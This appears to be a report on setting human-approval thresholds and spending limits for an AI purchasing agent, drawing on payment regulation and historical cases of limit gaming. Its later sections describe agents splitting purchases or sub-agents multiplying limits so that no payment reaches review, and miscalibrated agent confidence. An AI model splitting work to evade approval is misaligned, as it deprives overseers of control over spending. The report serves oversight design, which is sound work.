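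The threshold also determines how many requests the reviewer receives, so a firm can't measure *d* once and treat it as fixed. Suppose that a larger firm has one reviewer, who catches 70 percent of harmful payments when there are 20 requests a day. Each additional request lowers the rate by one percentage point. The firm is considering three thresholds, and would lose the whole amount of any harmful payment:

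| Threshold | Requests a day | Their total value | Detection rate | Expected loss prevented | Cost of reviews | Net benefit a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,850 | 60 | $1,960,000 | 30% | $588 | $540 | $48 |
| $18,000 | 40 | $1,660,000 | 50% | $830 | $360 | $470 |
| $30,000 | 20 | $1,200,000 | 70% | $840 | $180 | $660 |

A firm that assumed a detection rate of 70 percent would calculate a threshold of $12,850. The reviewer would then receive 60 requests a day, and the detection rate would fall to 30 percent. Recalculating with 30 percent gives a threshold of $30,000, which cuts the queue to 20 requests a day and restores the rate to 70 percent. The firm would then calculate $12,850 again, and could switch between the two thresholds indefinitely. Of the three thresholds, only $18,000 is consistent with the detection rate it produces.

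However, the best threshold is higher than $18,000, because the formula leaves out the attention that each review takes away from other payments. Suppose the firm has a threshold of $30,000 and considers also reviewing one payment just below it. The review would prevent about $21 of expected loss and cost $9, for a gain of $12. But the extra request would lower the detection rate on the other 20 payments by one percentage point, which would cost about $12. The firm would gain nothing from this review, and it would lose money by also reviewing smaller payments.

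If a second reviewer shares the queue, the firm can lower the threshold to $18,000. Each reviewer then gets 20 requests, and the detection rate stays at 70 percent. The net benefit is about $800 a day, which is $140 more than with one reviewer at $30,000. The cost of reviews already includes the time spent on them, so the second reviewer is worth having if the firm has other useful work for the rest of their day.

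If a reviewer can handle only 20 requests well, the firm should also choose those requests by expected loss instead of payment size. A $10,000 payment to a changed account, with a 2 percent chance of harm, has an expected loss of $200, while a routine $60,000 payment has an expected loss of $60.

The steady decline in this example is an assumption, and a real reviewer's attention might hold up for longer and then drop sharply. A firm could test this by planting fake invoices on quiet and busy days.

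### When a machine should decline to decide

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) solved a simpler version of this problem for pattern-recognition systems, such as machines that read printed characters. These machines can leave a character to a person instead of classifying it. Chow showed that a machine should do this whenever its most likely answer has less than a certain chance of being right, and that this threshold depends on the costs of errors and of human help. If a misread character costs $1 and a person's help costs 5 cents, the threshold is 95 percent.

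Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to declining and leaves out mistakes by the person who takes over. For the purchasing firm, this means setting *d* to 1 and *f* to 0, which reduces the formula to *p* × *L* > *c*. With *p* at 0.001 and *c* at $5, the threshold is $5,000, the same as the firm's current one. That threshold would be right if the firm's manager never made a mistake. The manager's errors account for the whole difference between $5,000 and $12,850.

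Later research on "learning to defer" accounts for human error. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train a model together with a rule for handing cases over to a person. Ideally, the model hands over a case when the person is more likely than the model to be right about it. A hard case can therefore stay with the model if the person is even more likely to get it wrong.

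The purchasing firm would estimate *d* separately for each kind of mistake. Suppose the manager catches 90 percent of inflated bills but only 20 percent of altered account numbers. On a $15,000 payment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, a review prevents an average loss of $13.50 if the danger is an inflated bill, but only $3 if it is an altered account number. Since a review costs $9, it is worthwhile only for inflated bills. For altered account numbers, software that compares the number with the last one used would be cheaper and probably more reliable.

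*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves et al., 2024) adds a limit on how many cases each person can take, and tests its method on fraud detection with simulated analysts. The method assigns cases as a group, so it avoids the error of judging each review in isolation. But it needs each person's capacity as an input, so a firm would still have to find out how many requests its reviewers can handle.

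### Where the estimates go wrong

The formula gives an accurate threshold only if the estimate of *p* is accurate, and that estimate is usually poor. A firm that has found no harmful payments among its last 500 might have a true rate as high as 0.6 percent or as low as 0.01 percent. The threshold would be about $2,100 at the higher rate and $129,000 at the lower one.

The agent can supply its own estimate, but this may be misleading. If the agent reports 99.9 percent confidence but is right only 99 percent of the time, the firm would set the threshold at $12,850 when it should be about $1,280. The firm can test the agent's estimates by grouping past actions by stated confidence and counting the mistakes in each group. It would need to check several hundred actions to distinguish 99 percent from 99.9.

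Even an agent whose confidence is accurate on average will probably be as confident about a forged invoice that fools it as about a real one. Using low confidence to trigger a review is therefore safer than using high confidence to cancel one.

Rare, very large losses are even harder to estimate. Suppose that 99 out of every 100 harmful actions cost the firm $5,000, and the other one costs $5 million because the agent deletes every customer's order history. The average loss per harmful action is about $55,000, and the rare case accounts for 91 percent of it. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the $5 million loss happens once in 100,000 actions. If the agent takes 30 actions each working day, that is about once every 13 years, on average. Until it happens, a firm relying on its own records would estimate the average loss at $5,000, one-eleventh of the true figure.

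The formula also doesn't account for whether the firm could survive the loss. It treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $5 million the same as a certain loss of $5. That might be reasonable for a multinational, but the $5 million loss would bankrupt a firm with $1 million in the bank.

### A fixed ceiling

For these reasons, a firm should have a fixed ceiling as well as a calculated threshold, and require approval for any action that exceeds the lower of the two. It can base the ceiling on what it could afford to lose, much as a broker considers a customer's ability to pay. If the purchasing firm could absorb a loss of $20,000 without missing its payroll, it might set the ceiling at that amount.

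The ceiling matters most when the formula gives a surprisingly high threshold. If the firm estimates that only 1 payment in 100,000 is harmful, the threshold is about $1.3 million. The threshold also rises when an overloaded reviewer catches fewer harmful payments, and it becomes infinite if the reviewer catches none. With a ceiling of $20,000, payments above that amount still go to a person. They should go to someone outside the ordinary queue so that they don't add to the overload.

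The ceiling is arbitrary, since the formula doesn't produce it, and it will sometimes require reviews that aren't worth their cost. But the cost is small: if the calculated threshold is $30,000 and two payments a day fall between the ceiling and that threshold, the extra reviews cost about $18 a day. In return, the firm gets some protection against its own bad estimates.

A review doesn't make a huge loss acceptable, however. If an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing $5 million and the reviewer catches 70 percent of harmful actions, the firm still expects to lose $1,500 each time it approves such an action. It would do better to reduce the possible loss by backing up the order history and keeping only a few days' money in the account the agent uses.

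### Counters that reset when a customer authenticates

European payment law sets thresholds that depend on both recent activity and measured fraud. It normally requires "strong customer authentication" for electronic payments, meaning the customer must prove their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which has applied since September 2019, lists the exceptions.

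Two of them cover small payments:

| | Online payments | Contactless payments in shops |
|---|---|---|
| Most for one payment | €30 | €50 |
| Most for earlier payments since the last authentication | €100 | €150 |
| Or, number of payments since then | Five | Five |

To skip authentication, a payment must be within the single-payment limit and satisfy either of the two counters. Suppose the bank uses the amount counter and a customer makes a series of €30 online payments. The first four go through. Before the fifth, the earlier payments total €120, which is over the €100 limit, so the customer must authenticate. Because the counter excludes the new payment, a customer can spend up to €130 without authenticating.

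If the counter tracks the number of payments instead, the customer could make six payments of €30 without authenticating, or €180 in total, because the sixth has only five before it. But a customer making €1 payments would also have to authenticate after six, while the amount counter would allow about a hundred. A firm using an AI agent could apply both counters and hold for human sign-off any payment that exceeds either limit.

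These counters reset when the customer authenticates, while a daily limit resets at midnight whether or not anybody has looked at the payments. The purchasing firm could similarly require approval once the agent has spent $20,000 since the manager's last review. Authentication usually stops a thief who has stolen only a card, but a manager who approves one $6,000 invoice learns nothing about the ten payments before it. The firm should therefore reset the counter only after the manager has looked at those payments too.

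The regulation also lets customers authenticate once for a list of trusted payees and then pay them without authenticating each time. Adding or changing a payee requires authentication again. This is a good model for regular suppliers, because it puts the check at the point where an altered bank account would enter the system.

### Higher limits for lower fraud

A third exception allows larger online payments to go through without authentication if the payment provider has a low fraud rate:

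| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, bank transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its rate over the previous 90 days by dividing the value of fraudulent online payments by the value of all online payments of the same type. It must count fraud even if it later recovers the money. For example, a provider with €100 million in online card payments and €50,000 of fraud has a rate of 0.05 percent. It may exempt card payments of up to €250, but would have to cut fraud to €10,000 to exempt payments of up to €500.

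Even a provider with a low fraud rate must analyse each payment as it happens. If it finds, for example, malware, an unusual location or abnormal spending, it can't use the exception and must authenticate the customer.

The figures can be compared with the formula by multiplying each limit by its fraud rate, which gives a rough expected loss on the largest exempt payment. For bank transfers, this loss is 1.5 cents at the €100 limit and 2.5 cents at the other two. That is close to the formula, which allows the limit to double when the chance of harm halves. For cards, the expected loss is 13 cents at €100, 15 cents at €250 and only 5 cents at €500, so the regulation is much stricter at the highest limit. The comparison is approximate because the fraud rate covers authenticated payments as well as exempt ones.

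If a provider's fraud rate exceeds the maximum for a limit, the provider must tell the regulator immediately and explain how it will reduce the rate. After two consecutive quarters above the maximum, it must stop using that limit. For example, the maximum card fraud rate for the €250 limit is 0.06 percent. If a provider's rate rises from 0.05 percent to 0.07 and then 0.08 percent, it loses the €250 limit after the second quarter above the maximum but keeps the €100 limit. It can use the €250 limit again after one quarter at or below 0.06 percent, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence.

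The provider must also have its method and reported fraud rates audited every year. An independent external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that. The audits seem a sensible precaution, because providers benefit from reporting low fraud. A company that sells agents would likewise benefit from reporting low error rates if its customers raised their limits based on those rates.

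These figures are still in force, but the EU is replacing the law behind them. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, adopted its position on the new payment law on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. As of early November, the European Parliament had not held its final vote. The compromise text (Council of the EU, 2026) contains no new amounts. It gives the European Banking Authority a year after the law takes effect to draft new exceptions, based on fraud risk, the amount and frequency of payments, the payment channel and whether the payer is a consumer. Most of the law would apply 21 months after taking effect, so the current figures will probably last until at least late 2028.

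Under the new text, a provider could require authentication even when an exception applied, and customers would have to authenticate to raise their spending limits online. Firms should adopt both rules for agents. The software should always be able to request sign-off on a suspicious payment, even one within the limit, and a person should approve any increase in the limit.

### Raising an agent's limit after a good record

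A firm can't simply copy the European fraud rates for its agent, because the agent makes too few payments for its error rate to be stable. In 90 days, the purchasing agent might make 1,900 payments averaging $2,000, or $3.8 million in total. A single mistaken payment of $4,800 would raise its error rate from zero to 0.13 percent. On the European scale for cards, that one mistake would move the agent from the highest limit to the lowest. A bank with millions of payments has a much more stable rate.

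The firm can instead work out how many clean actions it needs before it can rule out a given error rate. If 1 in 1,000 actions is harmful, and mistakes occur independently, the chance that *n* actions in a row are clean is 0.999 to the power *n*. This falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3,000, and would be even lower if the error rate were higher. After 3,000 clean actions, the firm can therefore claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000.

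The firm can then put the rate into the formula to find the threshold that the record supports:

| Rate the firm can rule out | Clean actions needed | Time at 30 a day | Calculated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10 working days | $1,280 |
| 1 in 390 | About 1,170 | 39 working days | $5,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 100 working days | $12,850 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 4 years | $129,000 |

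The number of clean payments required rises almost in proportion to the threshold, at about 23 for every $100. To double the threshold from $5,000 to $10,000, the firm would need roughly another 1,170. The ceiling remains necessary because even four years without a mistake, as in the last row, wouldn't make the firm any better able to afford a loss of $129,000.

After one harmful action, the firm can keep the existing record, but it would need about 4,700 actions in total, rather than 3,000, to support a rate below 1 in 1,000. It shouldn't restart the count after each mistake and wait for 3,000 clean actions, because a poor agent would eventually achieve that by chance. The same problem arises if the firm tries several agents and keeps the one with the best record. If ten agents each have a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one of them completes 3,000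 actions without a mistake.

The firm also has to check payments before counting them as clean. If its checks find only 70 percent of harmful payments, it needs about 4,300 apparently clean ones, instead of 3,000, to support the same claim. Some frauds take weeks to discover, so the firm would be wise to count only payments that are at least a few months old. The European rules require providers to report fraud separately for authenticated and exempt payments. The purchasing firm should likewise keep separate error rates for payments that the manager reviewed and payments that went straight through, because a higher threshold would enlarge the second group.

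A firm should probably lower limits faster than European providers have to. Waiting for two bad quarters makes sense for a bank whose fraud rate varies a little from month to month. If an agent sends $4,800 to the wrong supplier, the firm should reduce the agent's limit that day, find the cause, and then decide how much of it to restore. A threshold may also need to fall when the agent has done nothing wrong, for example because the firm has less cash. Trading firms must similarly adjust their limits when liquidity falls.

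An agent with a good record should get a higher limit but still have every action checked. Surapani and colleagues argue that software should authorise each action when the agent requests it, instead of relying on broad permission granted at the start. An agent with 3,000 clean payments might be allowed to pay up to $12,000 without sign-off, but the software should still check every payment against that limit.

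### When the record stops counting

An agent's track record is evidence about a particular model doing a particular task. If 3,000 clean payments were all below $5,000, they are weak evidence about payments of $50,000, which may go to different suppliers under more complicated contracts. The evidence is weaker still if most of the payments went to the same 40 suppliers, because the agent was then repeating a few easy decisions. The payments are almost no evidence about whether the agent can safely delete records.

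After a model change, an agent's past record is no longer a reliable guide to its performance. This is easy to miss because the agent may keep the same name, login and instructions but make different mistakes. The firm's contract with the agent's supplier should therefore require notice before the model changes. New tools can have a similar effect. Surapani and colleagues cite a study of public repositories that found 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

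The firm can test the new model on its last 3,000 invoices without letting it pay them, and compare the payments it proposes with the correct ones. This might take a few hours instead of 100 working days. But the old invoices contain only old kinds of fraud, and the model may behave differently once it has real tools, as some models did in *DelegationBench*. A reasonable compromise would be to set the threshold at about $1,280 after a clean test, and raise it as the model builds up a record of real payments.

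## How are limits split and gamed?

People who face a limit often change the size or description of a transaction so that it passes. Banks and governments have dealt with this for decades, and court cases, official inquiries and purchasing records show how it happens. Some people were hiding a crime, but others only wanted to avoid paperwork or get an order through.

### Cash deposits under $10,000

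American banks must report any cash deposit or withdrawal of more than $10,000 to the government. A customer who wants to avoid the report can make several smaller deposits instead. This is splitting by size, and American law calls it structuring.

The $10,000 threshold dates from 1970, when that amount was worth more than $80,000 in today's money. Roland reported in July that members of Congress want FinCEN, the Treasury agency that collects the reports, to raise it (*US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). FinCEN's director said that the Treasury may do so, but a related rule proposal left the change out. But until 1 March 2027, certain businesses in eight counties of Texas and New Mexico must also report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000, under an order described in Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along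 southwest border* (2026).

A lower threshold makes splitting more work but doesn't prevent it. A customer with $9,500 can avoid a report with one transaction in most of the country, but would need ten of $950 each at the businesses under the order. The lower threshold also gives the government many more reports about people who have done nothing wrong.

Congress made structuring a crime in 1986. Courts at first held that prosecutors didn't have to prove a defendant knew structuring was illegal, but in 1993 a federal appeals court disagreed. The Supreme Court considered the question in the case of Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000. He arrived with $100,000 in cash, learned the casino would have to report it, and went round the local banks buying cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each. He plainly meant to avoid the reports, but he said he didn't know this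 was illegal.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, the court ruled in 1994 that the government had to prove he did know. Prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators hadn't collected that kind of evidence. Congress changed the law within months. Prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement (govinfo's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*). The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It rises to ten if the person is also breaking another law, or if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

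A shopkeeper can therefore legally deposit $9,000 every evening if that is what the shop earned, but splitting $18,000 into two deposits to avoid the report is a crime, even if the money was earned honestly.

A firm shouldn't make its approval threshold depend on whether someone meant to evade it, though it makes sense to ask about purpose before sending someone to prison. Twelve mistaken payments of $4,800 cost the firm just as much if nobody planned to keep them under $5,000. An agent's purpose would also be much harder to establish than Ratzlaf's.

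### Contracts priced just under a threshold

Governments usually let officials follow a simpler procedure for purchases below a set value. Officials can stay under this threshold by estimating a low price. Researchers can detect this because it leaves an unusually large number of contracts valued just below the threshold, a pattern economists call bunching.

The Czech Republic introduced a threshold of this kind in July 2006. For contracts below it, a public body could invite at least five firms of its choice to bid instead of opening the bidding to every company. The threshold for construction was 20 million Czech crowns (CZK), or about $1 million. Eligibility depended on the public body's own estimate of the contract's value, so the people who made the estimate might also prefer the simpler procedure.

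In *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement* (2015), an early version of their 2017 article, Palguta and Pertold studied more than 45,000 Czech procurements from 2005 to 2010. They grouped the contracts by estimated value into bands CZK 250,000 wide and fitted a smooth curve to the number in each band, leaving out the three bands just below the threshold. They used the curve to estimate how many contracts those three bands would have held without the new rule.

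For construction, the bars held about four times as many contracts as the curve predicted, an excess of 581. Services had about twice the predicted number, and goods about 1.7 times. Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* instead divides the extra contracts by the height of an average bar, which gives 9.35 for construction. This ratio depends heavily on bar width. In the paper's online appendix, it ranges from 5.5 to 11.6 for different widths, while the number of extra contracts only varies between 574 and 677.

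Comparing the data with a smooth curve can also make an ordinary habit look like manipulation, because people like round numbers and CZK 20 million is one. Palguta and Pertold therefore compared the same bars before and after the reform. In 2005 there was no statistically clear excess below the future threshold. After the reform, the number of contracts in the bar closest to the threshold rose by 156 percent for construction, 113 percent for goods and 182 percent for services. The construction cluster also stayed at the threshold as building costs rose, whereas it probably would have moved if the government had simply needed many projects of that size.

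The extra contracts made up about 11 percent of all those awarded under the simpler procedure, so most officials using it were probably buying things that really did cost less than the threshold.

The effect on who won the contracts is more worrying. At the time, Czech companies could issue bearer shares, which belong to whoever holds the certificate, so nobody could trace the owners. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) reports that the chance of a firm with anonymous owners winning roughly tripled among manipulated contracts, an increase of about three percentage points in construction. Relative to the official estimate, these firms charged 8.9 percentage points more for construction and 6.3 points more for services than traceable firms that also won contracts just below the threshold. There was no clear effect for goods.

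It is hard to think of an innocent reason why firms with hidden owners win more often, and at higher prices, when officials choose the bidders. Still, anonymous ownership doesn't prove corruption, and some officials may have lowered their estimates just to save time.

In 2012, the Czech government halved the construction threshold because officials could abuse the freedom it gave them (Palguta and Pertold, 2016, *K čemu vede (ne)transparentnost veřejných zakázek?*). In 2016, it raised the threshold to CZK 50 million, according to *Discretion and Political Favoritism* (Celis, Titl and Schotanus, 2024).

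### When avoiding the rule helped

Officials in Italy also kept contracts below thresholds, but the public often seems to have benefited. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) examines about 35,000 public works contracts from 2000 to 2005. Officials could more easily limit an auction to firms they had invited if the contract was below €300,000, and the procedure was simpler still below €200,000. There were 88 percent more contracts than expected just below €200,000 and 124 percent more just below €300,000.

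The manipulation came almost entirely from bodies run by appointed officials, such as ministries and the national road authority. Municipalities and provinces, whose leaders are elected, showed no bunching. Coviello and colleagues suggest that elected leaders feared a scandal. For the appointed bodies, they estimated what the manipulation did to the contracts:

| Outcome | Just below €200,000 | Just below €300,000 |
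|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | 5% lower | 24% lower |
| Winning discount on the official price | 4% higher | 11% lower |
| Duration of the works | 11% shorter | 14% shorter |
| Delay in finishing | 15% shorter | 35% shorter |
| Cost overrun | 17% lower | 35% lower |

Officials seem to have used their freedom to rehire firms that had done good work before. As a result, they got a smaller discount at the higher threshold.

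A change in the law supports this interpretation. In July 2006 Italy cut the €300,000 threshold to €100,000, which removed any reason to price a contract at €299,000. The stricter rule stopped the gaming but made the results worse. In the range where appointed bodies had bunched their contracts, their use of restricted auctions fell 49 percent relative to the trend among elected bodies. Their projects took 29 percent longer and their delays rose by 92 percent.

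The Czech and Italian findings may differ because the countries' institutions do. The two studies also measured different things. Palguta and Pertold had no data on delays or cost overruns, so they would have missed some of the benefits that Coviello and colleagues found. The Italian results are averages, which Coviello and colleagues say are compatible with some officials taking bribes.

American evidence is closer to the Italian. *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2021) examined federal contracts from 2006 to 2016, during which the threshold for simplified purchasing rose from $100,000 to $150,000. Contracts bunched below the threshold, and those above it faced more rules and had more delays, overruns and cancellations. Raising the threshold also led to more than 4,000 extra contracts a year, which suggests that agencies had been giving up some purchases to avoid the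 extra rules.

Carril estimated that the stricter rules cost the two sides an average of $12,800 per contract, and that officials acting in the government's interest handled over 82 percent of contracts. Given those estimates, the best threshold was $345,000. The actual threshold is now $350,000, which is still lower than Carril's estimate after adjusting for inflation. That estimate also depends on a simplified model of how officials behave, and would fall if more of them were careless or corrupt.

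A firm that finds many payments just under its $5,000 threshold should therefore investigate before assuming misconduct. Employees may be telling the agent to keep purchases below $5,000 because the manager takes three days to answer. In that case, a faster review or a higher threshold might help more than a stricter rule. If the payments mostly go to one unfamiliar supplier at high prices, the Czech explanation is more likely.

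### Shrinking a purchase or splitting it

Bunching alone doesn't show whether officials shrank a contract or split it into several. Carril found evidence that splitting did not cause the American bunching. Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to measure the two separately in Colombia.

In one example, an official needs something worth $7,250 when the threshold is $7,112. The official can record an estimate of $6,900, which is called shifting, or buy it as two contracts of $4,000 each, which is called splitting. Splitting also raises the total to $8,000 here. It is illegal in Colombia, but shifting is not.

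The two methods leave different traces. Shifting moves contracts from just above the threshold to just below it, so the total number of contracts stays the same. Splitting increases that number and can also remove contracts from far above the threshold, since an official can divide either a $7,250 purchase or a $20,000 one.

In Colombia, public bodies with larger budgets have higher thresholds, so Ivars and Olave Cruz could compare bodies of nearly the same size on either side of a budget boundary. In about 120,000 contracts from 2018 to March 2024, shifting was the main method at the lower threshold, while splitting seemed to be the main one at the higher threshold. They found almost no harm around the lower threshold, where the number of bids, the duration of the work and the share of repeat winners did not change.

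Another weakness of the Colombian rules is that they apply the threshold to a contract's estimated value but don't cap payment at that estimate. The government paid more than the estimate in 13 percent of the contracts awarded by the simplest procedure. The purchasing firm could accidentally copy this weakness by testing its threshold only when the agent places an order. A $4,900 order could then pass without review and become a $5,600 bill after delivery charges. The firm should also test the bill against the threshold.

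### Changing the measure at JPMorgan

A limit can also stop working when somebody changes how the firm calculates the number being limited. In 2012 the bank JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The positions were so large that other traders called the person behind them the "London Whale".

The bank limited these trades partly by value at risk, an estimate of the most that a portfolio would lose on nearly all trading days. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2013 that the investment office making the trades exceeded its limit in January 2012 and pushed the whole bank over its own limit for several days. The bank temporarily raised the limits. At the end of the month it adopted a new model for the office, and the office's reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million.

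The traders kept adding to their positions rather than halving them, and the portfolio's net notional value roughly tripled in the first quarter, from $51 billion to $157 billion. In May the bank went back to its old model and revised its published average risk figure for that quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Part of the problem was an arithmetic mistake. The bank's own review found that a spreadsheet had divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rises from 99 to 101, the change is 2 percent of the average but only 1 percent of the sum, so the market looked half as volatile as it was.

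The investment office had argued that the old model overstated its risk, and perhaps some staff sincerely believed this. But the office wanted a lower number and helped develop the model that produced one. It also exceeded other limits, which the new model didn't affect, and the bank mostly let it continue, so even a correct measurement would have needed someone willing to act on it.

The same thing can happen with the broker's calculation described earlier, in which a model predicts the share of open orders that will trade. If a new model predicted 40 percent instead of 70, the customer's calculated exposure would fall from $825,000 to $600,000, even though nobody had cancelled an order.

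For the purchasing firm, the equivalent would be a new version of its risk score. Suppose the update cuts the manager's requests from 40 a day to 20. The shorter queue would look like an improvement whether the new score identifies harmless payments more accurately or misses dangerous ones that the old score caught.

### False offsets at Société Générale

Many trading limits apply to a net position, meaning purchases minus sales. This is reasonable when gains on one side cancel losses on the other, but the limit is only as reliable as the records of purchases and sales.

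In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had bet about €49 billion on European share indices, more than the bank was worth. He had recorded false sales against his real purchases, so his position looked small and his desk appeared to be within its net limit of €125 million. The bank lost €4.9 billion as a result.

The bank's systems and staff had raised more than 70 alerts about his trades, but colleagues accepted his explanations or didn't follow up. In 2016 a French appeals court cut the damages he owed from €4.9 billion to €1 million, because the bank's weak controls had contributed to the loss.

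A limit on net spending can fail even when no one is dishonest. Suppose a firm limits its purchasing agent to $20,000 a day after subtracting refunds. The agent pays out $30,000 and records a $12,000 refund that a supplier has promised, which brings the total to $18,000. If the supplier never pays, the firm has spent one and a half times its limit. The New York Stock Exchange avoids this problem by adding purchases and sales together in its daily limit, though this would overstate the risk of a trader whose purchases and sales really do offset each other.

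### Archegos and its many banks

Archegos was an American firm that managed the fortune of its founder, Bill Hwang. It used swaps, contracts in which a bank pays the client if a share's price rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so Archegos could bet on a company without appearing among its shareholders.

Archegos made similar bets through several banks at once. Each bank knew the size of its own contracts but not the total. According to the SEC's complaint, that total reached $160 billion in March 2021, supported by about $36 billion of Archegos's own money. When several of the shares it had bet on fell that month, Archegos couldn't pay, and the banks sold the shares they held into a falling market. Together the banks lost more than $10 billion, including about $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

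Archegos had also misled the banks about its holdings, and a jury convicted Hwang of fraud in 2024. But an outside review for Credit Suisse found that Archegos had been far over one of the bank's own limits for months, and that staff had not forced it to reduce its positions. Knowing all of Archegos's holdings would have helped, but so would enforcing the existing limits.

The purchasing agent could do something similar on a small scale by ordering on credit. If six suppliers each allow the firm to owe $20,000, the agent can run up $120,000 of debt without exceeding any supplier's limit. The firm can spot this much more easily than Archegos's banks could, because all six accounts are its own and it can add them up.

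### Citigroup divides an order

In May 2018, four years before the typing mistake described earlier, Citigroup staff split an order for an ordinary reason. According to the PRA's notice, a client wanted to move its shares in three companies from another bank to Citigroup. Citigroup would do this by buying and selling the same number of shares at the day's closing price, so the two orders would cancel out.

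For one company, this meant buying and selling 3,516,027 shares, about one and a half times the normal daily trading volume. Each order was worth more than €20 million, the exchange's limit for a single order, so the exchange rejected both. The desk that handled rejected orders noticed the purchase and split it into orders for 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares. It sent only the first before the closing auction ended, and it didn't notice the rejected sale until after the auction.

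Citigroup had therefore bought two million shares, with no limit on the price, and sold none. The purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

The desk reduced the order because it was too large for the exchange, which the PRA describes as a normal step for an order of this size. Nobody was trying to evade anything. The desk didn't know that the purchase and the sale belonged together, because the trader hadn't mentioned it and the monitoring system didn't link related orders. The system also listed alerts without ranking them by size.

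Afterwards, Citigroup changed its software to keep orders within each exchange's limit. In an internal review, the bank said the software should have been able to split large trades automatically. Automatic splitting would have prevented the delay that left the second order unsent, but it would not have made the trade any smaller. A limit on single orders does little to control the total if software routinely splits any order that exceeds it. Citigroup also told the PRA that traders would need a senior manager's approval before sending orders with no price limit, which addressed the danger more directly.

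### Why agents split without meaning to

An agent divides its work because it can only request one tool call at a time, and because small steps are easier to carry out and check. Suppose an employee asks the purchasing agent to equip an office for twelve people. The agent buys desks for $4,600 and chairs for $3,900. It needs twelve laptops at $1,200 each, but no shop has more than four in stock, so it buys four from each of three shops for $4,800 a time. The firm has spent $22,900 in five payments, and none of them reached the $5,000 threshold. (These figures are also illustrative.)

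A manager would probably have wanted to see a $22,900 purchase. If the agent makes all the payments in one day, the $20,000 daily limit holds the last one, but by then the firm already has eight of its twelve laptops. If the agent spreads the payments over two days, nobody reviews any of them.

The problem grows when an agent splits a task among other agents. If the firm's software counts spending separately for each login, five agents with a daily limit of $20,000 each can together spend $100,000 a day. FINRA found that limits multiplied in the same way at brokers that gave one customer several user IDs.

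Helpers may also lack the information a reviewer needs. The one buying four laptops may have no information about the desks or the other eight laptops, just as Citigroup's desk didn't know about the matching sale. If that helper has to ask for approval, the manager can get an accurate description of a $4,800 purchase and still not know the total.

Unclear error messages can also lead an agent to split a purchase that needs approval. Some limits are only technical, such as a bank's maximum for a single transfer, and the accepted solution is to send two transfers. An approval threshold exists so that a person can decide about the whole purchase. If the payment software returns "amount too large" for both, an agent can't tell which kind of limit it has met and may reasonably treat them alike.

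The method that exposed the Czech officials relied on contracts clustering just below a threshold, so it probably wouldn't find this kind of splitting. An agent that divides its work by supplier or by item will make payments such as $900, $2,300 and $4,600, which don't cluster just below $5,000. To recognize that several payments were one purchase, the firm would have to know which task each belonged to.

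## Which limits still work when actions are split?

A limit on the running total still works when an agent splits a purchase, because five payments of $240 add up to $1,200. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between agents on blockchains, found that authorisation policies limit single transactions but don't account for cumulative spending.

### Building a running total

Suppose the purchasing firm gives its agent an allowance for office supplies, with a limit of $250 per payment and $1,000 in any 24 hours. (These amounts are illustrative.) Before each payment, the firm's software takes four steps:

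1. It identifies the owner of the total, meaning the agent or group of agents that the limit covers. It uses the login and the firm's own records, not anything the agent writes in the request.
2. It reserves the amount, by adding it to the owner's total before the bank receives the request.
3. It compares the new total with the limit. If the total is too high, it removes the reservation and holds the payment for a person.
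4. It confirms the reservation when the bank has paid, or releases it if the payment failed.

On Monday the agent buys supplies from several shops:

| Time | Payment | Total for the past 24 hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | $240 | $240 | Paid |
| 11:00 | $240 | $480 | Paid |
| 14:00 | $240 | $720 | Paid |
| 16:00 | $240 | $960 | Paid |
| 16:30 | $240 | Would be $1,200 | Held for the manager |

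The manager should see all five payments, with the supplier, the items and the task for each. A manager who saw only the fifth would probably approve it, because it would look like any other $240 purchase.

If the manager approves the payment, the firm has to decide whether it counts toward the total. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment protocol for agents that use cryptocurrency. The protocol counts approved payments like any others, so the total would rise to $1,200, and every further payment would need approval until some of the earlier ones were more than 24 hours old. The method in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) instead records an approved payment as a separate exception, so the ordinary total would stay at $960 and the agent could still spend $40 alone. Wang's method seems safer if the manager tends to approve requests quickly.

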